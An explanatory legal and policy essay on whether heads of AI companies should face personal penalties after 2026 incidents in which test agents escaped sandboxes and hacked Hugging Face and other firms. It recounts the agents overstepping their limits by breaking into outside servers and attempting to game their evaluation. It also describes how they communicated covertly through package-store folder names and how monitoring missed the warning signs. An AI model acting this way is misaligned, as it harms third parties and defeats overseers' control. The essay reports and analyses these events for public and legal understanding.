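# Personal penalties for AI company leaders who lose control of their systems

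## How a company can lose an AI system, and who can be held to account

Personal liability means that the law can make an individual, and not only their company, pay or face punishment. Managers in banking, mining and pharmaceuticals have faced some form of it for decades. Proposals to extend it to the heads of AI companies multiplied after the summer of 2026, when several of the largest developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Supporters want the leaders of a company that loses an AI system to face fines, lawsuits or even prison. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on how the company lost the system.

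### Theft, escape and misuse

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Theft here means taking a model without the company's permission, usually by copying the weights. The thief might be an outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, or an insider, such as an engineer leaving for a rival. It is not theft when a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, as some developers do.

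In an escape, an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set, and the developer either does not know of it or cannot promptly stop it. If a system exceeds its limits and an engineer shuts it down a minute later, the company has a fault to fix but has not lost the system. The systems most likely to escape are agents, which Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes as a model that makes decisions joined to software that lets it act on other systems. Below, "loss" means either theft or escape.

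Misuse differs from the other two, though public debate often confuses it with them. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write convincing fake bank letters is abusing a service that the company still controls. The company can close the account and tighten its filters. Misuse also involves a human wrongdoer acting for his own purposes, so the legal question becomes how far a supplier is responsible for its customer's actions.

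Theft and escape differ in whether anyone can undo the damage. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may not even notice the theft. The thief can make more copies faster than any court can order their deletion. Arrests and damages may follow, but they do not make the model secret again. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, and its filters stay behind on its own servers. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it to remove its learned refusals.

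An escaped agent, by contrast, usually still runs on the developer's machines, because every step it takes needs the weights and the processors. The developer can stop the agent by cutting off its access to them, although the passwords it copied and the programs it planted elsewhere remain. If a system copied its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control, however, the developer would be as helpless as after a theft.

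### The Hugging Face incident

The best documented escape so far happened in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a long technical report on the incident on 26 August. The other long account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises.

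The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct route to the internet. The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began to leave one another messages in the names of Artifactory's folders, and then used a previously unknown flaw to make Artifactory connect to the internet for them.

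On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day it uploaded a dataset designed so that Hugging Face's servers disclosed confidential files when they processed it. Within hours agents were running their own commands on those servers, and less than 13 hours after that they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI now sells.

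METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and some 700 agents in the attack itself. The agents had worked out how to generate the exam answers within hours, so they were not trying to steal them, as early press accounts claimed. They wanted information from Hugging Face about the automated scorer, which they believed would check *how* they had got each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack was pointless. No human had told the agents to take part, and the transcripts show agents recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joining in anyway.

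Blame depends more on what OpenAI knew and when. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and instances of forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

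OpenAI learned of the break-in indirectly. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, that it did not know whose agent it was, and that it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alarm flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, where agents were by then gaining administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the two companies realised that they were probably chasing the same intruder. *OpenAI, independent firms publish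 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the models and locked away their weights by 23 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had rewarded agents for probing systems they should have left alone, when doing so got a task done. But it says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Together, these statements describe a company in which some employees had seen the danger signs but the people running the response had not put them together. METR did not test this part of the account, because the effectiveness of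 OpenAI's safeguards and of its investigation were outside the agreed scope. The account of who knew what therefore rests on OpenAI's word, with some checking by advisers it hired.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". The more useful term is "near miss", which means a loss of control that causes little or no lasting harm but could have caused much more. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, and the company did not sue.

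The news prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The test environments had been left open to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, Irregular. Claude had not copied itself out in any of the three incidents. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies during Irregular's tests in May, and said that it had kept quiet because the model did no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar breach and said that it involved no escape from a secure testing space, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three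 Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

### Who the law can reach

The law treats a company as a person. It owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, and it is legally separate from its directors and officers (the chief executive and other senior managers). If a plumbing firm's fitter floods a kitchen, the householder sues the firm, and the managing director who was across town owes her nothing. But if he had done the job himself and left a joint loose, she could in most legal systems sue him as well, because his title does not excuse his own wrongs. The difficulty with large companies is that the person in charge does none of the plumbing but decides how many fitters to hire and how long each may spend on a job.

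Limited liability is a separate rule that protects shareholders, who can lose only what they put in. Someone who buys £1,000 of shares in a café chain that collapses owing £5 million loses £1,000. The rule protects executives only in so far as they are also shareholders, as founders usually are, although people often assume it protects executives in general. If a disaster is big enough, a company can owe its victims more than it has, and because shareholders don't have to pay the difference, the victims are not fully compensated.

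Civil and criminal law can both apply to the same event. If a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist may bring a civil claim against him for her hospital bills and lost wages. She must show that her account is more likely true than not, and his insurer will probably pay. The state may also prosecute him for dangerous driving. The prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and the driver may be sent to prison, a penalty that insurance can't cover. In many trades, a regulator can also fine people or bar them from their jobs without a criminal conviction.

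An AI system does not count as a person in this scheme. At a Senate hearing in late September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on what happened at OpenAI over the summer. The result, he said, would read like an indictment with a confession inside it (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). This seems a fair description of the conduct, but it does not make anybody guilty. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, points out that the American and English rules for attributing a crime to a company both require a human being who acted with a guilty mind, and the agents' remarks to themselves about being out of scope do not meet that requirement. A court therefore has to ask what the people in the company knew and how careful they were.

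### The ladder of fault

Lawyers sort the answers into a ranked set of fault standards. The names and exact wording vary by country, but the standards are roughly these.

| Fault standard | What the accuser must prove | The driver and the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | He meant to cause the harm | He steers at her |
| Knowledge | He was practically certain that it would happen | He drives on through a gap that he can see is too narrow for both |
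| Recklessness | He knew of a serious risk and unjustifiably took it | His mechanic has told him that the brakes are failing, and he drives to work anyway |
| Gross negligence | His carelessness fell far below what a reasonable person in his position would show | He has not had the brakes checked in ten years |
| Negligence | He took less than reasonable care | He glances down at the radio |
| Strict liability | He caused the harm; his fault is irrelevant | The brakes fail the day after a faultless service, and in some countries he pays all the same |

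Even on the lower rungs, carelessness alone is not enough for a civil claim. According to the panel Keith covered, a negligence suit generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Serious crimes are mostly on the upper rungs, with exceptions that matter for company officers.

For a chief executive, the most important distinction is between recklessness and gross negligence. Recklessness requires that he actually saw the risk, so a single written warning can decide the case. An executive who makes sure warnings never reach him may therefore be harder to hold liable than one who asks for them. Courts have ways of dealing with deliberate ignorance, but someone has to prove that it was deliberate. A gross negligence standard avoids most of this problem because it depends on what a reasonable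 person in his position would have seen.

The incidents of 2026 have already made it a little harder for any AI company to claim that a break-in by its agents came as a surprise. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after a second, third or fourth break-in a company can no longer say it did not know its agents could do such things, and that the next one would be "at a minimum knowing". On the usual definitions, that is one level too high. A company that knows agents sometimes break out is aware of a risk, which fits recklessness. Knowledge would require practical certainty that a particular run will end in somebody else's servers.

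### Two cases

Two invented cases will help to test the proposals and the existing rules.

In Case A, the head of security at an AI company tells the chief executive in writing that the weights are poorly protected and that an upgrade is urgent. The chief executive postpones the upgrade, which would delay a product launch. Some weeks later, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights.

In Case B, agents in a training run leave their test environment and break into a hospital's network, though nobody told them to. The hospital's systems go down, and doctors have to postpone operations.

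Case A has a named person, a decision and a dated memo, so recklessness looks provable if the delay was unjustifiable. Companies often put off upgrades, so a court would want to know how likely a theft seemed and what the company gained by waiting. The harm is much harder to establish. A criminal third party stole the model, the model may do nothing visible for years, and there may be nobody outside the company with an injury to sue over.

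In Case B the injury is clear and the patients can be identified, but the harm is hard to trace to anyone's decision. If the company resembled OpenAI in early July, some engineers had noticed odd behaviour, someone on call had judged an alarm to be minor, and the chief executive had heard about neither. He knew only that agents sometimes escape, as every head of an AI company has known since that summer. A prosecutor could argue that this general awareness amounted to recklessness, but I suspect few juries would agree unless he had received a more specific warning. A civil claimant could more easily argue that a reasonable leader makes sure alarms reach someone able and willing to stop the run. A law that requires the chief executive to have known of this particular breakout would leave no one at the top liable for the harm at the hospital, while a law based only on his position would make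 him liable even if the safeguards were good.

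## The proposals: fines and prison for AI company leaders

Two bills in the US Congress and one in the British parliament could send people to prison for how they build or run AI systems. None had become law by early October 2026. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would punish hacking by AI agents whose makers or users took too little care. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would punish anyone who builds certain systems, even if nobody loses control of them. The British bill, from Labour MP Alex Sobel, would do the same.

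To convict a zookeeper whose tiger got out, a prosecutor must show how it escaped and what he should have done to prevent it, whereas she can convict a man who keeps a tiger in his flat just by showing that he had it.

### Hacking by agents: the Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley outlined his plan in a Washington Post article on 29 September and at a Senate hearing he chaired the next day. By 1 October he and Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and has separate rules for those who run agents and those who make them.

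An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to install reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences.

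In MeriTalk's wording of the operator's rule, the agent is the one that acts recklessly. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and it is hard to see how a court would establish whether software was aware of one. Hawley's description is easier to apply. MeriTalk quoted him as writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which means the user must be reckless. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what a rival charges, and it breaks into the rival's accounts. On Hawley's description, the shopkeeper is guilty only if he knew there was a serious risk of something like this. If the test is the agent's conduct, he might be guilty simply because the agent behaved outrageously.

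The standard looks lower for developers. "Reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are terms associated with negligence, although Hawley wrote of companies that design their agents "in a reckless fashion". A start-up that had never considered whether its agent could hack would have a defence to a charge of recklessness, but not to a charge that it had reason to know. The distinction matters less for the largest companies, because they measure their agents' hacking ability themselves.

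A trial would therefore depend mostly on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In the Hugging Face case, a prosecutor could point to the package store that all the sandboxes shared and to the fact that the test continued after the alarm in June. The defence could point to the sandboxes and to a previously unknown software flaw. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators at Hawley's hearing that agents work so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. A developer could argue that closer supervision was therefore unreasonable to expect, and the prosecutor could answer that a company unable to supervise 1,200 agents should run fewer of them.

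The bill is less clear about whether a chief executive could go to prison. Murphy said it "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time". But the bill places the duty to install safeguards on the developer, which is normally a company and so cannot be imprisoned. To convict the chief executive, a prosecutor would have to show that he personally took part in the offence, unless the law also made officers liable for the company's failures.

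Hawley mostly talks about companies. He calls agents products, and he told the hearing that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. His principle is "if you break it, you pay for it". He had already proposed a similar bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would classify AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product liability claims against the companies, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The law in most industries ordinarily makes companies pay for defective products but doesn't send their chief executives to prison. On prison, the reported wording of the new bill supports Hawley's description better than Murphy's.

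Case B, in which agents leave a training run and disrupt a hospital, is close to what the senators have in mind. The company was running its own agents, so it was both operator and developer. A court could convict it if its safeguards fell short. The chief executive, who had not heard of any alarm, would probably not be convicted. In Case A, where a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, the bill would not apply. Someone committed a hacking offence, but the company was the victim.

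Graham and MeriTalk both describe the bill as imposing liability for hacking incidents. If two developers had equally poor safeguards, apparently only the one whose agents happened to hack something could be prosecuted.

### Building a banned system: Sanders, Casar and Sobel

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. They justified it largely by the summer's escapes. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover its breach, though by OpenAI's own dates it took nine days. The bill's prison terms, however, are for breaking a permanent ban and a temporary pause, not for escapes.

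*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill's definition covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. A temporary pause would also apply to any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

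The sponsors tightened the main definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. One could argue that today's best models already meet that definition. The press release issued with the bill, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. An executive who risks prison needs to know which systems the law forbids, but even the newer wording doesn't make clear which domains count, or whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

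The threshold for the pause is much clearer. Engineers estimate how many operations a training run will need before they start it, because they have to pay for them. The threshold is also low by current standards. By most estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already above it. Companies could keep offering many of their existing chatbots, but would have to stop work on the next generation.

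The sponsors' summary sets a maximum prison term of 20 years for "persons" who violate the pause or the ban, or try to get round them. Companies would face what it calls the "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also gives 20 years as the maximum "in some cases". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports more narrowly that the prison terms and fines would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to unaffiliated individuals, who recklessly violate the law. On that account, a junior engineer at a large company would probably not face prison for working on a banned system, but her chief executive could, as could a programmer building one alone. The article also reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and that the government could seize intellectual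 property and other assets connected with the violation.

Recklessness would be easy to prove against an executive who approved a large training run during the pause, since he would have seen the budget. The recklessness standard matters more for the ban itself, because it may be unclear until training is over, or even later, whether a system outperforms people in most domains. If the law required intent, an executive could say he had been aiming for a system just below that threshold. Under a recklessness standard, the prosecutor has to prove only that he saw a serious risk of crossing it and unjustifiably went ahead. The company's internal forecasts would be the obvious evidence, and an executive who had told investors to expect superintelligence within a few years would struggle to deny that he had seen the risk.

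Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison suits a ban, because someone who secretly builds a bomb has committed a serious crime even if it never goes off. It is little help in deciding how to treat the operator of a licensed power station that has an accident, and the bill likewise contains little about lawful developers who lose control of their systems. The new department would look for dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. It could also order a company to take a system off the internet or disable it. Defying such an order might well be a crime, but if a company had its charter and obeyed its orders, its chief executive would not go to prison just because a system escaped.

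In Case B, the prison term would depend on whether the company was training a system above the threshold during the pause. If it was, the chief executive could be convicted even if no agent had ever left its sandbox. If the training run was lawful, he would face no penalty under this bill, regardless of how many operations the hospital had to postpone.

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". Their support is evidence that some people close to the technology think it is dangerous, but engineers have no special expertise in whether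 prison is the right way to enforce a ban.

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill takes the same approach in Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted it, and Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, without government backing. It defines the forbidden systems by the damage they could do to national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's description of the danger as a system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities in their work. This definition avoids any comparison with human intelligence, but someone would still have to judge what an untested system could do to a government.

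The British bill would support the ban by creating new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also allow work that leads towards superintelligence to be monitored and restricted. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives no maximum prison term or fault standard, both of which would matter a great deal to British executives. The bill is unlikely to become law, since private members' bills very rarely do. ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

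Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, came closer to punishing loss of control in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposed strict liability for harm done by the most capable and autonomous systems. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and would face criminal penalties in the worst cases. The chief executive in Case B could be liable under the gross negligence standard even though he had not heard of any alarm.

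### Penalties that stop at the company

Some legislators have responded to the same incidents without proposing penalties for individuals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability when a system might cause catastrophic harm.

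Companies would also have to report incidents and could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Of all the bills, this one deals most directly with a developer's inability to stop a system promptly, which is what turns a malfunction into an escape. It would have helped less at OpenAI in July, because a kill switch is useful only after the company has noticed something wrong.

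A $20 million fine would ruin almost any individual, but it is small for a company that spends billions on computers, unless the company commits a great many violations. This difference explains much of the appeal of personal penalties, although a legislature could also raise the company's fine.

An Illinois bill would instead protect developers from liability for the gravest harms, provided that they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Its supporters and Hawley therefore agree that a reckless developer should be liable, but disagree about one that was merely careless. Many jurors might see OpenAI's handling of the early warnings as careless rather than reckless.

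As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of these bills makes it an offence to let somebody steal a model's weights. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest. According to Tom's Guide, it would forbid people to acquire or distribute superintelligence as well as to build it. That would cover the thief but not the chief executive in Case A, who postponed a security upgrade after a written warning, even though his recklessness would be easier to prove than the other executive's.

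### The case against

President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, saying it could hold back American technology. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, met AI executives in private. The meeting produced a safety accord, which Johnson described as a series of voluntary commitments and Trump called "morally binding", MeriTalk reported. The accord reflects the White House's view that companies should take the lead on safety without the threat of punishment. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, responded at the hearing that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound". His objection is fair, at least as it applies to the executives who most need restraining.

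Hawley differs from most of his party on this, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted. His Republican colleagues at the hearing worried mainly about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly urged that America stay competitive.

The argument is strongest against the Sanders-Casar bill, since a pause on large training runs in one country would give developers elsewhere time to catch up. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls to prevent this, but the pause would begin at once and treaties take years. The argument is weaker against the Hawley-Murphy bill, because a duty to install reasonable safeguards would cost companies some money and slow them down, but probably much less than a pause would. Fear of China is even a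 reason to support liability when a model is stolen, since a Chinese agency that copied an American model would get the results of the research without doing it. Senators who want to stay ahead therefore have good reason to make companies guard their weights.

*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a commentary in the conservative outlet RedState, also objects to Hawley's proposal on principle. It argues that liability for a crime should fall on the people who commit it, and compares the proposal to making carmakers pay when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. Its example is TA419, a group of hackers in China who impersonated Trump administration officials to trick their targets.

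This argument is sound for misuse, where a person chose to do wrong. It does not fit an escape, because no person was controlling the system. A closer comparison would be a driverless car that leaves its maker's test track and hits a pedestrian. Few people would say the maker bears no responsibility. The comparison supports making the company pay, but it gives no reason to imprison the company's head, and the same is true of Hawley's product analogy.

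RedState also warns that heavy penalties would have a chilling effect on development. Hawley hopes for a similar effect, and predicted at the hearing that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their agents if they knew they were liable. He and RedState disagree about whether the work that would slow down is worth having. A vague offence is likely to discourage more harmless work than a precise one, because careful executives will avoid anything that might be covered. This makes the definition of superintelligence a concern, along with how courts would read "reasonable safeguards" in the first few years.

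Not all of the executives side with the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have called for more government oversight, the Los Angeles Times reported. Hawley distrusts these calls because he says AI companies have also backed measures that would exempt them from competition law and give them a part in writing the rules. He criticized "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". An executive can sincerely want his industry regulated without wanting to face prison himself. But if he has publicly warned that his product might be catastrophic, a prosecutor can use that warning as evidence of what he knew.

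Neither of the American bills that threaten prison looks likely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times sees little chance for the Sanders-Casar bill in a Republican-controlled Congress, and RedState doubts that Hawley's proposal will advance so late in the session. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

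### The bills compared

The table gives each bill's position in early October 2026.

| Bill | What triggers the penalty | Who is exposed | Fault standard | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | An agent does hacking damage | Whoever runs the agent | Knowingly running it, plus recklessness about the damage | Prison; Hawley says he would increase existing criminal penalties | Introduced in the Senate |
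| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | A hacking incident after the developer failed to install reasonable safeguards | The developer, normally a company; Murphy says its heads too | Knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack | Criminal penalties and civil liability; Murphy says prison for company heads | Introduced in the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building or deploying superintelligence, or breaking the pause on advanced AI | Certain company decision-makers, unaffiliated individuals, and companies | Recklessness for individuals | 20 years in prison; for companies, loss of authorisation and forfeiture of assets | In committee |
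| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Developing a banned system | Anyone who commits the new offences | None reported | Large fines or imprisonment; no maximum term reported | Introduced as a private member's bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Breaking duties on shutdown and incident reporting | Developers only | None reported | $20 million per violation | Introduced in the House |

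## What existing law can do to an AI company's leaders

Until Congress passes one of these bills, a prosecutor who wants to charge the head of an AI company has to use laws written for other wrongdoers. Civil claimants have more legal options. A few new statutes cover models that companies have lost control of, but their penalties are mostly fines on companies.

### Hacking laws

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who break into computers on purpose, which is why Hawley and Murphy want to amend it. One of its main offences covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. Another covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage" after intentionally getting into a computer, so it doesn't cover a developer who was merely careless.

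Under Justice Department guidance, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors should also be ready to show that the accused knew the facts that put the computer off limits to him. In Case B, where agents leave a training run and disrupt a hospital, nobody at the company had that knowledge. The engineers started the training run without knowing that it would affect a hospital, and the chief executive knew less than they did. The damage would be easy to prove, and the Act treats interference with medical care as an aggravating harm, but the agents accessed the computers, and they cannot be defendants.

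A small change in the facts would give the prosecutor a much better case. Suppose someone tells the chief executive on Monday that agents are inside the hospital's network, and he lets the run continue until Friday because he wants the results. He has known since Monday that the access is unauthorised, and he could have ended it. His lawyer could still argue that failing to stop a program is not the same as accessing a computer.

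Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Elimu Kajunju believes that after several break-ins the next one is "at a minimum knowing", but acknowledged that applying the CFAA would be complicated.

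Bailey's reading of the current text is better, since knowing that agents sometimes break out is only awareness of a risk. But American courts treat a person as knowing something if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That rule might apply to an executive who ordered his staff to delete the network logs so that nobody could tell where the agents had been, but it would not apply to one who merely hired too few people to read them.

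Paul Ohm's comparison of the agents to employees, which he presented to the Senate, would help a prosecutor less than it seems to. An employee who hacked Hugging Face to get his work done would be guilty of a crime. A court might convict the company too, because American law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job for its benefit. But the chief executive would be guilty only if he had ordered the crime, helped with it or joined in a plan to commit it.

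English law has much the same limit, since the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a hacker to know that his actions are unauthorised. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends reforms to the law, has considered whether autonomous systems leave gaps in liability. Samiul Huq, writing for the Society for Computers and Law, describes two of its examples. In one, a company's AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing. The company may escape conviction because nobody had the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. In the other, a robot injures a child even though its maker took every reasonable precaution. The maker may not be negligent, even if the injury was foreseeable.

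The Commission thinks a gap alone does not justify changing the law, because the law has never made somebody liable for every harm. Reformers have to show that the gap is unacceptable given the purposes of civil and criminal liability. If the company in Case B had excellent safeguards and was unlucky, it is in the same position as the robot's maker, and few people would want to imprison anyone. The gap is harder to defend if the company's safeguards were poor, because hacking law treats a careless company the same as a careful one.

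Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, legal scholars whose work Huq discusses, would fill the gap by holding people responsible instead of punishing the software. Companies would designate "Responsible Persons" with statutory duties, and they would commit a crime if they breached those duties negligently or recklessly.

### Wrongs that executives take part in

Civil claimants do not usually have to prove that anybody meant to break in. In America, a company officer is personally liable for a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) if he commits it, directs it or takes part in it, even when acting for the company. One example is a plumbing firm's managing director who leaves a joint loose. An executive can also take part in a tort by making a decision.

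In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue the individual directors of her condominium owners' association. She had put up outdoor lights after a burglary, but the board made her disconnect them, and that night an intruder attacked and robbed her. The court said a director could be liable if he knew, or should have known, that a hazard under his control might injure someone and carelessly failed to deal with it. The woman also had to show that a prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

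The case closely resembles Case A, where the chief executive postpones a security upgrade and a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. In both, someone in charge was warned about security and decided against the precaution, and a criminal took advantage. The main difference is that Frances T. was hurt and could sue, whereas in Case A there may be no injured person to bring a claim. California courts have also been more reluctant to make officers pay for purely financial losses caused by carelessness than for physical injuries. If the thieves later used the model to crash a hospital's computers, an injured patient would therefore have a better claim against the chief executive than a business that lost a week's trade.

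In Case B, the patients would have to identify a decision he made, because his senior position alone would not make him liable. He might have approved training on hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off, or refused to pay for people to watch the agents overnight. If they found no such decision, they would have to argue that he should have known enough about the danger to step in. They would also have to persuade the court that he owed a duty to strangers in a hospital and that his carelessness caused their injuries.

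Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the hacking statute gives victims another civil claim, for which a loss of $5,000 can be enough. But victims must show a violation of the statute, so they face the same intent requirement. The statute also expressly rules out claims for negligent software design, which many victims of an escape would want to bring. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company, but that duty protects the company rather than victims such as the hospital.

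### Florida's case against Sam Altman

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant in nine of its ten counts. These nine include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The remaining count, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

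The complaint is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The state alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide and helped people plan violence, that it collected children's data without parental consent, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the complaint more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not originally about a loss of control.

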